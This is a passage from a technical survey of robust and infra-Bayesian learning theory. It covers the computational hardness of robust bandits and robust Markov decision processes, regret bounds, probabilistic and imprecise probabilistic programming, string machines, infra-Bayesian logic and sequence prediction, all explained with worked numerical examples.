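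In the construction, an arm has one coordinate for each link. An outcome has two non-negative numbers, $p_i$ and $q_i$, for each point, and the arm determines only the mean difference between them, $t_i$. The reward is the sum of all the $p_i$ and $q_i$, so the adversary minimizes it by setting one number in each pair to zero. The guaranteed reward is then the sum of the absolute values $|t_i|$. To make this sum large, the planner has to choose the sign of each $t_i$, which amounts to choosing a group for each point. If the largest cut has $k$ links, the best guarantee is proportional to $\sqrt k$.

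The arms may form a polytope, which is a shape with flat faces, such as a cube. If the polytope is a simplex, the learner can run Exp3 on its corners, because it has only one more corner than it has dimensions. But a cube in 50 dimensions has 100 faces and about $10^{15}$ corners, which is too many to run Exp3 on directly.

The proof of hardness for the cube uses the geometry of the disc example, where the guaranteed reward rises as the line moves away from the centre. In the proof, an arm has one coordinate for each point of a network, and the distance from the centre grows with the sum of $(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all the links. That sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. Each corner divides the points into two groups, and the sum is four times the number of links between the groups, so the best arm gives a maximum cut. If the arms formed a ball instead, a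 standard matrix calculation would maximise the sum.

**Trilinear constraints.** In the efficient case, the matrix $C$ that multiplies the outcome is the same for every arm. Kosoy and Pathak also considered constraints in which $C$ depends linearly on the arm. A chain of such equations can multiply an arm's coordinates together, so the reward becomes a cubic function of the arm. The maximum of this function gives the size of the largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) in a network, and finding that size is NP-hard.

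The hypotheses in this construction all make the same predictions, so the learner has nothing to learn. Because each hypothesis allows only one mean outcome per arm, the adversary cannot affect the expected reward. The only difficulty is computing which arm is best. Kosoy's 2024 class includes these problems, so her $\sqrt T$ guarantee covers bandits for which no efficient algorithm exists, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

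These hardness results concern the worst case, and their constructions need many dimensions, so some extensions of the linear class may not be hard. But the simplex result is a serious limitation, because most credal sets in the theory's usual examples, such as coins and urns, are sets of distributions over finitely many outcomes.

### Easy planning with hard learning

An efficient planner does not guarantee an efficient learner. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each arm and each hypothesis is a group of $k$ points chosen from $n$. The outcome of each round specifies which pairs of points are joined. If the true hypothesis is the group $U$, every pair within $U$ must be joined, and the adversary chooses which other pairs are joined. The reward for playing a group is the fraction of its pairs that are joined.

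Planning is trivial, because playing $U$ guarantees the maximum reward of 1. But suppose the adversary shows the same network in every round, and it contains a clique of $k$ points. The learner earns 1 only by playing such a clique, and otherwise loses at least one pair's share of the reward, so it must find a clique to have low regret. A network of 100 points has about 17 trillion groups of 10. An efficient learner with low regret could solve the clique problem for every network, so every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm.

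More data cannot help, because the first outcome already shows the whole network. A planner cannot help either, because it only returns the group the learner gives it.

The example has finitely many arms and a reward that multiplies the coordinates of the arm and the outcome, so it lies outside the linear class. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether efficient learning would always be possible with a planner and some other natural subroutines. They also ask whether their techniques could give efficient learners in the more general setting of Appel and Kosoy, whose regret bounds extend to reinforcement learning but do not address computing time.

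## Robust Markov decision processes

The bandits that Kosoy and Pathak studied have no states, but a robot's actions change its situation, so it has to plan several steps ahead. Robust Markov decision processes extend the worst-case model to problems with states, and give every transition a set of possible distributions. Planning with them takes polynomial time under one strong assumption. Learning them from experience is harder, and the method with the best regret known takes exponential time.

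### The robust Bellman equation

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, whatever happened earlier. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

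$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In the robust version, the agent knows only that the distribution of the next state lies in a set $K(s,a)$, perhaps because it estimated the probabilities from limited data. Researchers call the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution "nature". The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in K(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

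Suppose success leads to a state worth 10 and failure to a state worth 0, with no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$. An action that succeeds with probability 0.7 is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. Another action succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so it is worth between 5.4 and 8.1. The robust agent values the second action at 5.4 and takes the first. A Bayesian who considers every probability in the range equally likely would value the second action at 6.75 and take it.

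The worst distribution depends on the values of the next states, which depend on worst distributions further ahead. Robust value iteration therefore starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At a discount of 0.9, 100 passes reduce the error by a factor of at least about 38,000.

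For simple sets, finding the minimum takes little computation. Suppose the next states are worth 10, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each probability may be off by 0.1. In the worst case, 0.1 of probability moves from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 6.5 to 5.5. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind that takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps for $n$ next states.

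### Rectangularity and its price

The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature chooses the distribution for each state and action separately. This assumption is called rectangularity because it makes the set of permitted choices a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Without it, nature's choice in one state could restrict its choice in another, so the agent could not calculate the minimum for each state separately.

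Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed robust value iteration for rectangular sets in 2005. Each pass solves one small minimisation per state and action, and the number of passes depends on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the precision required. For a fixed discount and precision, planning therefore takes polynomial time if each minimisation does. Some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the agent needs no memory or randomness.

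The drawback of a rectangular model is that it includes combinations of probabilities that cannot occur. Suppose a boat carries parcels across a lake and back, and earns a point for each crossing it completes on time. A wind that helps in one direction hinders in the other, so the crossing out succeeds with probability $\theta$ and the crossing back with probability $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ may be anything from 0 to 1. The boat makes equally many crossings each way, so it averages 0.5 points per crossing whatever $\theta$ is. A rectangular model allows $\theta$ to be 0 on the way out and 1 on the way back, which amounts to a headwind in both directions, so the guaranteed average under the model is 0. An agent using this model would choose any job that guaranteed 0.1 points per crossing over this one.

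A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, treats the uncertainty in different states as unrelated but allows links between actions in the same state. If two actions in a state succeed with probabilities $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, an agent that chooses between them with a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever $\theta$ is, while neither action alone guarantees any chance of success. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem with showing that randomised policies can be better under this assumption and that planning still takes polynomial time. s-rectangularity does not help in the boat example, because the two crossings start from different states.

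Memory can also help. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which $\theta$ is fixed at either 0 or 1, and the agent faces the same two actions every second step. Without memory, the agent can guarantee only half the possible reward. With memory, it can choose at random the first time, see whether it succeeded, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If nature could choose $\theta$ again at every visit, memory would not help.

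Planning can stay easy even when the uncertainty in different states is linked. In a factor model, every transition distribution is a mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors, and nature chooses each factor separately. Making a factor worse hurts the agent wherever that factor appears, so nature never has to help the agent in one state to hurt it in another. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the agent can solve such a model by treating it as fully rectangular. In a test in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a factor model gave a less pessimistic worst case than an s-rectangular set with the same budget of uncertainty. The wind on the lake involves a trade-off between states, so it does not fit a factor model.

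Planning with arbitrary links is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this holds even for convex uncertainty sets. To see how the difficulty arises, suppose the boat earns its reward only if both crossings succeed. The probability of this is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which nature minimises by setting $\theta$ to 0 or 1, so a choice from a continuous range becomes a choice between two values.

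According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the hardness proof connects many such unknowns by linear constraints. A very large reward pushes nature towards values near 0 or 1. The agent has only one action, so even calculating the worst case for a known policy is NP-hard. If a single constraint limits the sum of all the unknowns, the same construction produces only problems that can be solved by sorting, so it no longer proves hardness.

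### Exact planning

Robust policy iteration finds the exact solution, whereas value iteration may only approach it. The agent starts with any policy, calculates that policy's worst-case value in every state, chooses the action that looks best in each state under those values, and repeats until nothing improves.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, bound the number of rounds. Suppose the worst action in the current policy falls short of the best action in its state by $g$. Any policy that uses that action has an error of at least $g$, while the current policy's error is at most $g/(1-\gamma)$. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so after enough rounds the error is below $g/2$ and no later policy uses that action. At a discount of 0.9, 29 rounds are enough. With 100 states and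 five actions in each, at most 400 actions must be eliminated, which takes at most 11,600 rounds. At a discount of 0.99, the bound for each action rises from 29 rounds to 528.

Each round also requires calculating a policy's worst-case value, and until 2026 nobody had proved a polynomial bound on exact planning for some of the most common uncertainty sets. Asadi and colleagues proved one in January for sets that limit the error in each probability. They point out that a 2021 paper had claimed such a result without proof, relying on an argument that turns every corner of a set into an action for nature. A set can have exponentially many corners, so this argument does not give a polynomial bound. Their algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. In May, *On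 the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) extended the result to sets that limit the total error and proved hardness results for several other measures of distance.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) covers any set defined by linear constraints. The table combines its results with those of Zhong and Ye. In the table, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the total number of state-action pairs.

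| Nature's choices | Discount factor | Cost of exact planning |
|---|---|---|
| Limited error in each probability, or in total | Fixed | About $(A-S+1)(S^4+AS)$ operations |
| Limited total error, with a weight for each state | Fixed | About $(A-S+1)(S^7+AS\log S)$ operations |
| Any linear constraints, separate for each state and action | Fixed | Polynomial time |
| Any linear constraints, separate for each state and action | Part of the input | At least as hard as parity games |
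| Linear constraints that link actions in the same state | Part of the input | Polynomial memory is enough |

Parity games are two-player games on a network, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. In the example with 100 states, the bound in the first row is about 40 billion operations, which would take 40 seconds at a billion operations a second. At that speed, the number of operations in the second row would take more than a year. Both figures are for the worst case and leave out constant factors.

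### Learning when nature can react

In most research on robust reinforcement learning, the agent trains in a simulator that is assumed to be within some distance of reality. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that has no accurate simulator and must learn the sets of distributions from experience. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of a household robot's movements and the objects it handles, but people may react to the robot's past actions in ways that only a set of distributions can cover.

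Each episode counts as a single decision, in which the action is a policy for the whole episode and the outcome is everything that happens during it. As in a robust bandit, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$, and regret is measured against the highest lower expectation of any action. Measuring regret against the best policy in hindsight would be hopeless, because for some robust decision processes it grows exponentially with episode length.

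Their analysis extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. It measures how much regret an agent can suffer without learning anything from it. Let $\hat M$ be the agent's current forecast, which gives one distribution for each action. Let $v_{\hat M}(a)$ be the reward the forecast predicts for $a$, and $v_M^*$ the best guarantee under hypothesis $M$. For a hypothesis class $\mathcal C$, the coefficient is

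$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal C,\hat M)=\min_p\max_\mu\Big\{E\big[v_M^*-v_{\hat M}(a)\big]\;:\;E\big[D^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The agent chooses the probabilities $p$ with which it picks actions. An opponent then chooses weights $\mu$ on the hypotheses, with a total of at most 1. The first expectation is the regret. The second measures how far the forecast is from the hypotheses on the actions the agent takes, and so how quickly the agent could learn to tell them apart. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, $\tfrac12\sum(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$, from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the credal set, so it is zero if the forecast lies in the set.

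Suppose the forecast gives each of two levers a 0.5 chance of paying a point. The first hypothesis guarantees a chance of at least 0.5 on the first lever, and the second guarantees at least 0.8 on the second lever. Each leaves the other lever unrestricted. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent gets 0.3 points a round less than the guarantee. Pulling the first lever would never provide evidence of this, so the opponent can put full weight on that hypothesis. If the agent pulls the second lever, the squared distance between the forecast and the hypothesis is 0.051. With $\varepsilon^2$ at 0.01, the opponent can then put a weight of only 0.195 on the hypothesis. This lowers the regret from 0.3 to 0.058, so the agent should pull the second lever.

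Appel and Kosoy's algorithm solves this problem in every round and discards hypotheses whose total distance from the forecasts is too large. If $\beta$ bounds the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true hypothesis, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most about $2T$ times the coefficient at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, plus a term of order $\sqrt T$ for forecasts that overestimate the reward. The coefficient also gives a lower bound on regret. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below a power of $T$ with exponent less than 1.

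### Forecasts from a betting market

The forecasts come from a market like the one in logical induction, except that most of the bettors are hypotheses about the environment. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' expected total wealth stays the same whatever nature does. A true hypothesis gains wealth whenever the odds are far from its credal set. Because the wealth it can win is limited, so is the forecasts' total error. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared distance from its credal set stays below 12.2 with 99 percent probability, regardless of the number of rounds.

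The forecasts can still be too optimistic. Suppose that under the true hypothesis a lever pays at least 0.7 on average, and it in fact pays 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, so that bettor has no reason to object, but the agent will keep expecting more than it gets. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts overstate the reward.

For episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, the coefficient is at most about $\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$ and the total error about $HS^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Substituting these gives regret of order

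$$T\cdot\sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

Tian, Wang, Yu and Sra proved the best earlier bound in 2021, which was of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. One factor of $H$ in that bound comes from a different limit on the rewards. With that factor removed from the earlier bound, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

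### The open question about running time

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, because it has to choose among whole policies. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ deterministic policies. They asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a factor polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. Such an algorithm exists for games in which the learner sees its opponent's actions, but an agent in the world sees only the outcome, not the options nature had.

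*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) makes progress without that information by running a small bandit algorithm in every state. Over $K$ episodes, the method's regret ranges from order $\sqrt K$ against an opponent who never changes policy to order $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. If the opponent changes policy ten times in a million episodes, the bound is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 in the worst case, ignoring other factors.

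*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a basic version of this method cannot always reach $\sqrt K$ regret, because its estimates of losses later in an episode lag behind changes in the opponent's play. Suppose a state's loss is 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 episodes the algorithm that chooses the earlier actions receives estimates totaling at most 100, when the true losses total 10,000. Giving old data less weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

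Liu and colleagues' own algorithm has worst-case regret of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. It keeps a list of candidate tables, each a guess at the future loss from every state, and learns which tables to trust while adjusting the mixture in each state. Their standard of comparison is also stricter than Appel and Kosoy's, because it assumes the opponent moves at the same time as the learner. In a guessing game, a learner can guarantee half the points if the opponent moves at the same time, but none if the opponent sees its guess first, so the second guarantee is easy to match.

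There can be as many as $(HK+1)^S$ tables. With 10 states, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes, this limit is about $10^{40}$, and the running time grows with the 3.5th power of the number of tables. Liu and colleagues list finding a polynomial-time algorithm with the same $\sqrt K$ guarantee as an open problem.

Research on larger problems has concentrated on how much data is needed. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt K$ that depends on a measure of the problem's complexity instead of the number of states, plus an error from approximating the worst case. For one common type of uncertainty set, its bound on the data needed grows as $S^2A^2$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions. An earlier bound grew as $S^3A$ times a further polynomial factor. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the new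 bound is smaller by a factor of 100, before counting that further factor.

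## Programs and compositional languages as hypotheses

Planning and learning in a Markov decision process get harder as the number of states grows, and ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. A person would describe each kind of object once and then say how the objects affect one another, rather than list every joint state. A compositional language lets an agent do the same by building hypotheses from reusable parts, so a hypothesis about an enormous environment may take only a few lines.

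As with Solomonoff's predictor, short hypotheses limit the number of mistakes. If a hypothesis of at most 100 bits determines a whole sequence, a predictor that follows the majority vote of the hypotheses that still fit the data makes at most 100 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. But the predictor has to evaluate about $2^{101}$ hypotheses, so short descriptions reduce the data it needs but not the computing time. For an agent that has to act, they may not even reduce the data, as Kosoy's example of the 30-digit password shows. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues write in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that the theory is still poorly understood, and that it is unclear when splitting a problem into parts makes learning more efficient than solving it directly.

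### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also make random choices. Its output varies from run to run, so it defines a probability distribution over outputs. An "observe" statement adds evidence by discarding every run that contradicts it. The following program models a family with two children, at least one of whom is a boy, and returns whether both are boys.

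```
first  = flip(0.5)        # true means a boy
second = flip(0.5)
observe(first or second)
return first and second
```

The simplest way to find the posterior is to enumerate the runs. There are four, each with probability 0.25. The observation rules out the run with two girls, so the remaining runs have a total probability of 0.75. Only one of them returns "true", so the posterior probability of two boys is 0.25 / 0.75, or 1/3.

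Longer programs can define a function once and reuse it. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum illustrate this in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* with a deliberately false model of eye colour. With probability 0.1, a person's eyes are blue or brown at random. Otherwise, the person inherits the eye colour of one parent, chosen by a coin toss. The function that returns a person's eye colour calls itself to find the parent's, and it stores each answer so that repeated queries about the same person agree. This one definition covers a family of any size, while a Bayesian network would need a node for every relative.

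A language of this kind can express every distribution that a program can compute, even if fair coins are its only source of chance. For example, a program can return heads with probability 1/3 by using fair coin tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. It compares each digit with the corresponding digit of 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, and stops at the first difference. It returns heads if the random number is smaller than 1/3. This takes two tosses on average.

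### Observations that no program can process

Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that conditioning on an observation can be uncomputable, even when a program can generate all the quantities involved to any precision. They used a construction like this one. A program picks a whole number $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and then generates a random number $x$ between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Alongside each digit, it runs one more step of the $n$th program in a list of all programs. If that program halts, the next digit of $x$ is 0 with probability 2/3. Every other digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

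Computing each digit of $x$ takes a finite amount of work. But suppose an agent observes $x$ exactly and wants the posterior distribution of $n$. If the $n$th program halts, the likelihood of $x$ is either 4/3 or 2/3 of what it would be if the program ran forever. The agent could compare the posterior weight of $n$ with that of a program known to run forever, adjust for their priors, and learn whether the $n$th program halts. No general method can decide this, so none can compute the posterior.

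Conditioning is computable if the observation has positive probability, or if it includes independent noise with a known and sufficiently smooth distribution. Real measurements usually meet one of these conditions. The general noncomputability result therefore rules out an inference engine that accepts every program, but has little effect on most models that people write.

Inference engines in use accept narrower classes of programs, mainly for speed. Liell-Cock and Staton compare several in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (2026). Dice gives exact answers for programs with discrete outcomes, and Pluck extends this approach to recursive programs. Monad-bayes targets continuous distributions and relies on sampling.

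Dice avoids listing every run by compiling the program into a binary decision diagram. The diagram branches on one coin toss at a time and merges branches when the remaining tosses would affect the result in the same way. Suppose a program tosses 30 coins and returns whether the number of heads is even. There are about a billion runs, but at each toss the diagram only has to distinguish an even count so far from an odd one. It has 59 nodes, and a single pass over them adds up the probabilities. Other programs have no small diagram, and a poor ordering of the tosses can make a diagram far larger than necessary.

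### Networks with interval probabilities

These programs still need an exact probability for every coin. A credal network generalizes a Bayesian network by allowing intervals or larger credal sets in its tables instead of exact probabilities. In the earlier network about storms and trains, suppose the prior probability of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of exactly 0.2. After a cancellation, the posterior probability of a storm is between 0.23 and 0.53.

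The bounds occur at the ends of the interval. If all nine numbers in that network were intervals, there would be $2^9 = 512$ combinations of endpoints to check. In 2005, Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman showed that finding such bounds is NP-hard even in networks of bounded treewidth, where ordinary inference takes polynomial time. The best endpoint for one table can depend on the choices in other tables, so variable elimination can't choose the endpoints one by one.

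When treewidth is unrestricted, the problem is in a harder class, $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, whose problems combine a search with counting. The algorithm must search for the right combination of endpoints, and even checking one candidate requires ordinary inference in a Bayesian network, which is already #P-hard. However, a polynomial-time algorithm finds exact bounds for networks of yes-or-no variables that have no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

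### Coins with unknown probabilities

Liell-Cock and Staton brought the same kind of uncertainty into programs. Their language, Imp, has a second kind of coin toss, "knight", whose probability may be anything from 0 to 1. In their version of the two-child problem, one child is human and the other comes from an alien species with unknown birth statistics. If the alien is a boy with probability $a$, the probability that both are boys, given that at least one is, is

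$$\frac{0.5\,a}{0.5+0.5\,a}=\frac{a}{1+a},$$

which ranges from 0 to 1/2.

Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. If the unknown bias is fixed, the coins match with probability 1/2. But the standard mathematics for combining sets of distributions lets a later unknown depend on an earlier result, so swapping the two tosses changes the answer even though those lines of the program are unrelated. If the unknown coin comes first, the chance of a match is still 1/2, but if the fair coin comes first, an adversary can make it anything from 0 to 1.

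To prevent this, Imp gives every unknown a name, and tosses with the same name share a probability. The program's type, a label that the compiler checks before the program runs, lists the names. If a programmer combines two parts that use the same name, the compiler reports an error, and the programmer has to rename one of them. The compiler also rejects attempts to compute a single exact probability for a program that contains unknowns.

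An unknown coin can also represent a narrower interval if its outcome determines which of two ordinary coins to flip. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability of reaching the goal after two moves is therefore between 0.36 and 0.81.

To find exact bounds, Liell-Cock and Staton try every combination of 0s and 1s for the unknowns. This is enough because a probability changes linearly with each unknown when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum each occur at one of these combinations. The program compiles to one diagram, but $n$ unknowns require $2^n$ passes through it, each of which solves a counting problem. At a millisecond per pass, 20 unknowns would take about 17 minutes and 40 would take about 35 years. Computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, so a fast exact method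 for all programs is unlikely.

The same diagram supports two faster methods:

| Method | Passes for $n$ unknowns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | $2^n$ | Exact bounds |
| Gradient search | A fixed number of steps | May miss the true bounds |
| Interval arithmetic | One | Bounds that are safe but may be too wide |

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats an unknown that appears in several parts of a calculation as if it could vary separately in each. Suppose a game pays nothing if a coin of unknown bias lands heads. If it lands tails, a fair toss decides whether you win or lose 10 points. The expected score is 0 whatever the bias is, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −5 to 5.

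Gradient search starts with every unknown at 0.5 and repeatedly adjusts them all in the direction that improves the result, but it can get stuck. For example, if two coins have unknown probabilities of heads, the chance that they match can be anything from 0 to 1. But when both probabilities are 0.5, changing either one alone has no effect on that chance, so the search never moves. The usual remedy is to restart from random values.

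The researchers timed the methods on versions of Ellsberg's urn with up to 15 colours. Enumeration time grew exponentially, with 8,192 passes per query at 15 colours, while the other methods' times grew polynomially. Gradient search was accurate only up to nine colours, where enumeration needs just 128 passes. The test is also easy for interval arithmetic, because the query is the probability of the last colour. Only one path through the diagram produces that colour, so the bounds cannot become too wide.

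Imp applies Bayes' rule separately to each combination of unknowns, so a maximin agent that planned with it would still switch its bet on Ellsberg's urn.

### String machines

Kosoy instead starts her search for a "frugal" language from what can be computed efficiently. One of her candidates has only two operations, combining parts that do not interact and nesting fast processes inside slower ones. An agent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description, but real objects usually interact.

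String machines, another candidate, are built from automata. An automaton has a finite number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time, updating its state after each. Learning algorithms for automata usually take time that grows with the number of states, which can be a bad measure of complexity. For example, an automaton needs two states to check that one letter appears an even number of times in a string, one for even and one for odd. A single automaton that checks this for each of 30 letters needs $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion, although a list of 30 two-state automata describes it completely.

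Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, avoid the single large automaton by connecting small ones. Each small one is a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, which another transducer can take as input. A string machine is a loop-free network of transducers. It can run the 30 checks one after another, which takes more time but needs only a short description.

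Çataltepe and Kosoy proved that in any fixed machine of this kind, under mild conditions, the total length of the strings its transducers read grows at most linearly with the length of the input. But the total can grow exponentially with the number of transducers. If each transducer doubles the length of the string it receives, 30 in a row turn one symbol into about a billion.

The growth stays polynomial in the number of transducers $N$ if only about $\log N$ of them multiply the length, each by at most a fixed factor, and the others add at most polynomially many symbols. For example, ten doublings in a chain of 1,000 transducers lengthen a string by a factor of 1,024. These results limit how much the machine reads. Limiting its running time also requires knowing how long a transducer takes per symbol.

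The short descriptions probably do not make these machines more powerful. Çataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that the machines recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that ordinary automata can recognise, but they only sketch a proof.

The meta-vertex component does add power, because it runs a machine that another part has just built. With it, a string machine can recognise palindromes, such as "level", of any length. No ordinary automaton can do this, because it would have to store an unlimited number of letters. As the string machine reads a word, it builds a chain of checkers, adding one to the front for each letter. It then passes the word through the chain. Each checker removes the first remaining letter if it matches its own, and signals failure otherwise. Because the chain is in reverse order, the checkers remove the whole word only if it is a palindrome.

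How much power the meta-vertex adds is unknown. Çataltepe and Kosoy think these machines are probably limited to context-free languages, the class that simple grammars describe, but they may be more powerful. If the machine put each new checker at the end of the chain, it could apparently test whether the words before and after a marker are identical, a condition no context-free grammar can describe.

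String machines have no satisfactory measure of description length. Counting transducers ignores how complicated each one is, and counting their internal rules does not limit the running time of a machine that builds other machines. The results cover only deterministic machines, and there is no algorithm yet for learning a string machine from data.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

A language for infra-Bayesian hypotheses must also express what an agent leaves unspecified. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops Kosoy's idea of doing this with logical sentences. A hypothesis is a finite list of sentences about states and transitions, and longer hypotheses could get less prior weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

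Here a statement corresponds to a set of probability distributions and measures whose total is less than one, whereas in ordinary logic it is true of some objects and false of others. "And" takes the intersection of two sets, and "or" takes their union and adds every mixture of their members. For example, joining "the chance of heads is 0.4" and "the chance of heads is 0.6" with "or" gives the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

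Because "or" adds mixtures, some familiar laws of logic fail, including distributivity. Let $A$ be the statement that a coin is fair, $B$ that its chance of heads is 0.4, and $C$ that it is 0.6. "$B$ or $C$" allows any chance from 0.4 to 0.6, so "$A$ and ($B$ or $C$)" describes a fair coin. In ordinary logic this would be equivalent to "($A$ and $B$) or ($A$ and $C$)", but no probability distribution satisfies that statement.

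The logic can describe environments whose uncertainty grows. Suppose an object the agent cannot see switches between two places at each step with probability at least 0.9. After one step, the agent can be at least 90 percent sure where the object is. After ten steps, the guarantee is only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent.

The working version is first-order, so its statements can be about objects but not about other statements, and it is limited to finite sets. This is enough for environments with finitely many states. A higher-order version would let a hypothesis define general patterns and reuse them, but nobody has found a rule that consistently assigns a suitable mathematical object to every expression (a consistent semantics).

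Even for a single coin, there are infinitely many possible statements, so statements about statements need a notion of when two of them are close. The difficulty is that the natural semantics requires every operation to be continuous, giving similar results for similar inputs, but "and" is not continuous. For every $n$, the statement that a quantity is exactly 0 contradicts the statement that it is exactly $1/n$. But as $n$ grows, $1/n$ approaches 0, and in the limit the two statements are the same and therefore consistent.

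The researchers tried several repairs. If they allow discontinuous functions, translating a statement through two functions in turn can give a different result from translating it through both at once. If they blur each statement to include nearby possibilities, "and" becomes continuous but can increase the distance between statements, and repeated use might increase it without limit. They do not know whether these failures are technical or come from a deeper problem. Even if the semantics are fixed, an agent still needs an efficient way to reason with the sentences.

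### Learning from partial models

An agent can also use reusable parts by learning a model one part at a time, but it must then predict from an incomplete model. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner may predict several possible outcomes at once. Its prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, rain is always followed by cloud or sun. After rain, "cloud or sun" is always a correct prediction, but "cloud or snow" is a mistake even if cloud follows.

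Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in $N$ rounds is either constant, proportional to $\sqrt N$, or proportional to $N$, depending on the hypothesis class. The framework was originally meant to lead to computationally efficient compositional learning. When she announced the paper, Kosoy wrote that her attempts to derive this from the framework had not produced much, and that she was more optimistic about other approaches.

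One of these led to an efficient algorithm within a year. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) studies sequences that a straight-line program can generate. Such a program is a list of rules, each of which joins symbols or the results of other rules. For example, the Fibonacci words start with 0 and 01, and each later word joins the previous two: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. A program with 40 of these rules, each joining two parts, produces a word of 268 million symbols. The infinite Fibonacci word never becomes periodic, so no context tree of limited depth can describe it exactly.

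Her predictor divides the past into blocks, as LZ77 compression does. Each block is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. To predict the next symbol, the predictor finds every earlier occurrence of the current block and picks the symbol that followed most often. After "abcabdab", the current block is "ab", which was followed once by c and once by d, so the two are tied. If d comes next, the block becomes "abd", and only the second earlier occurrence still counts.

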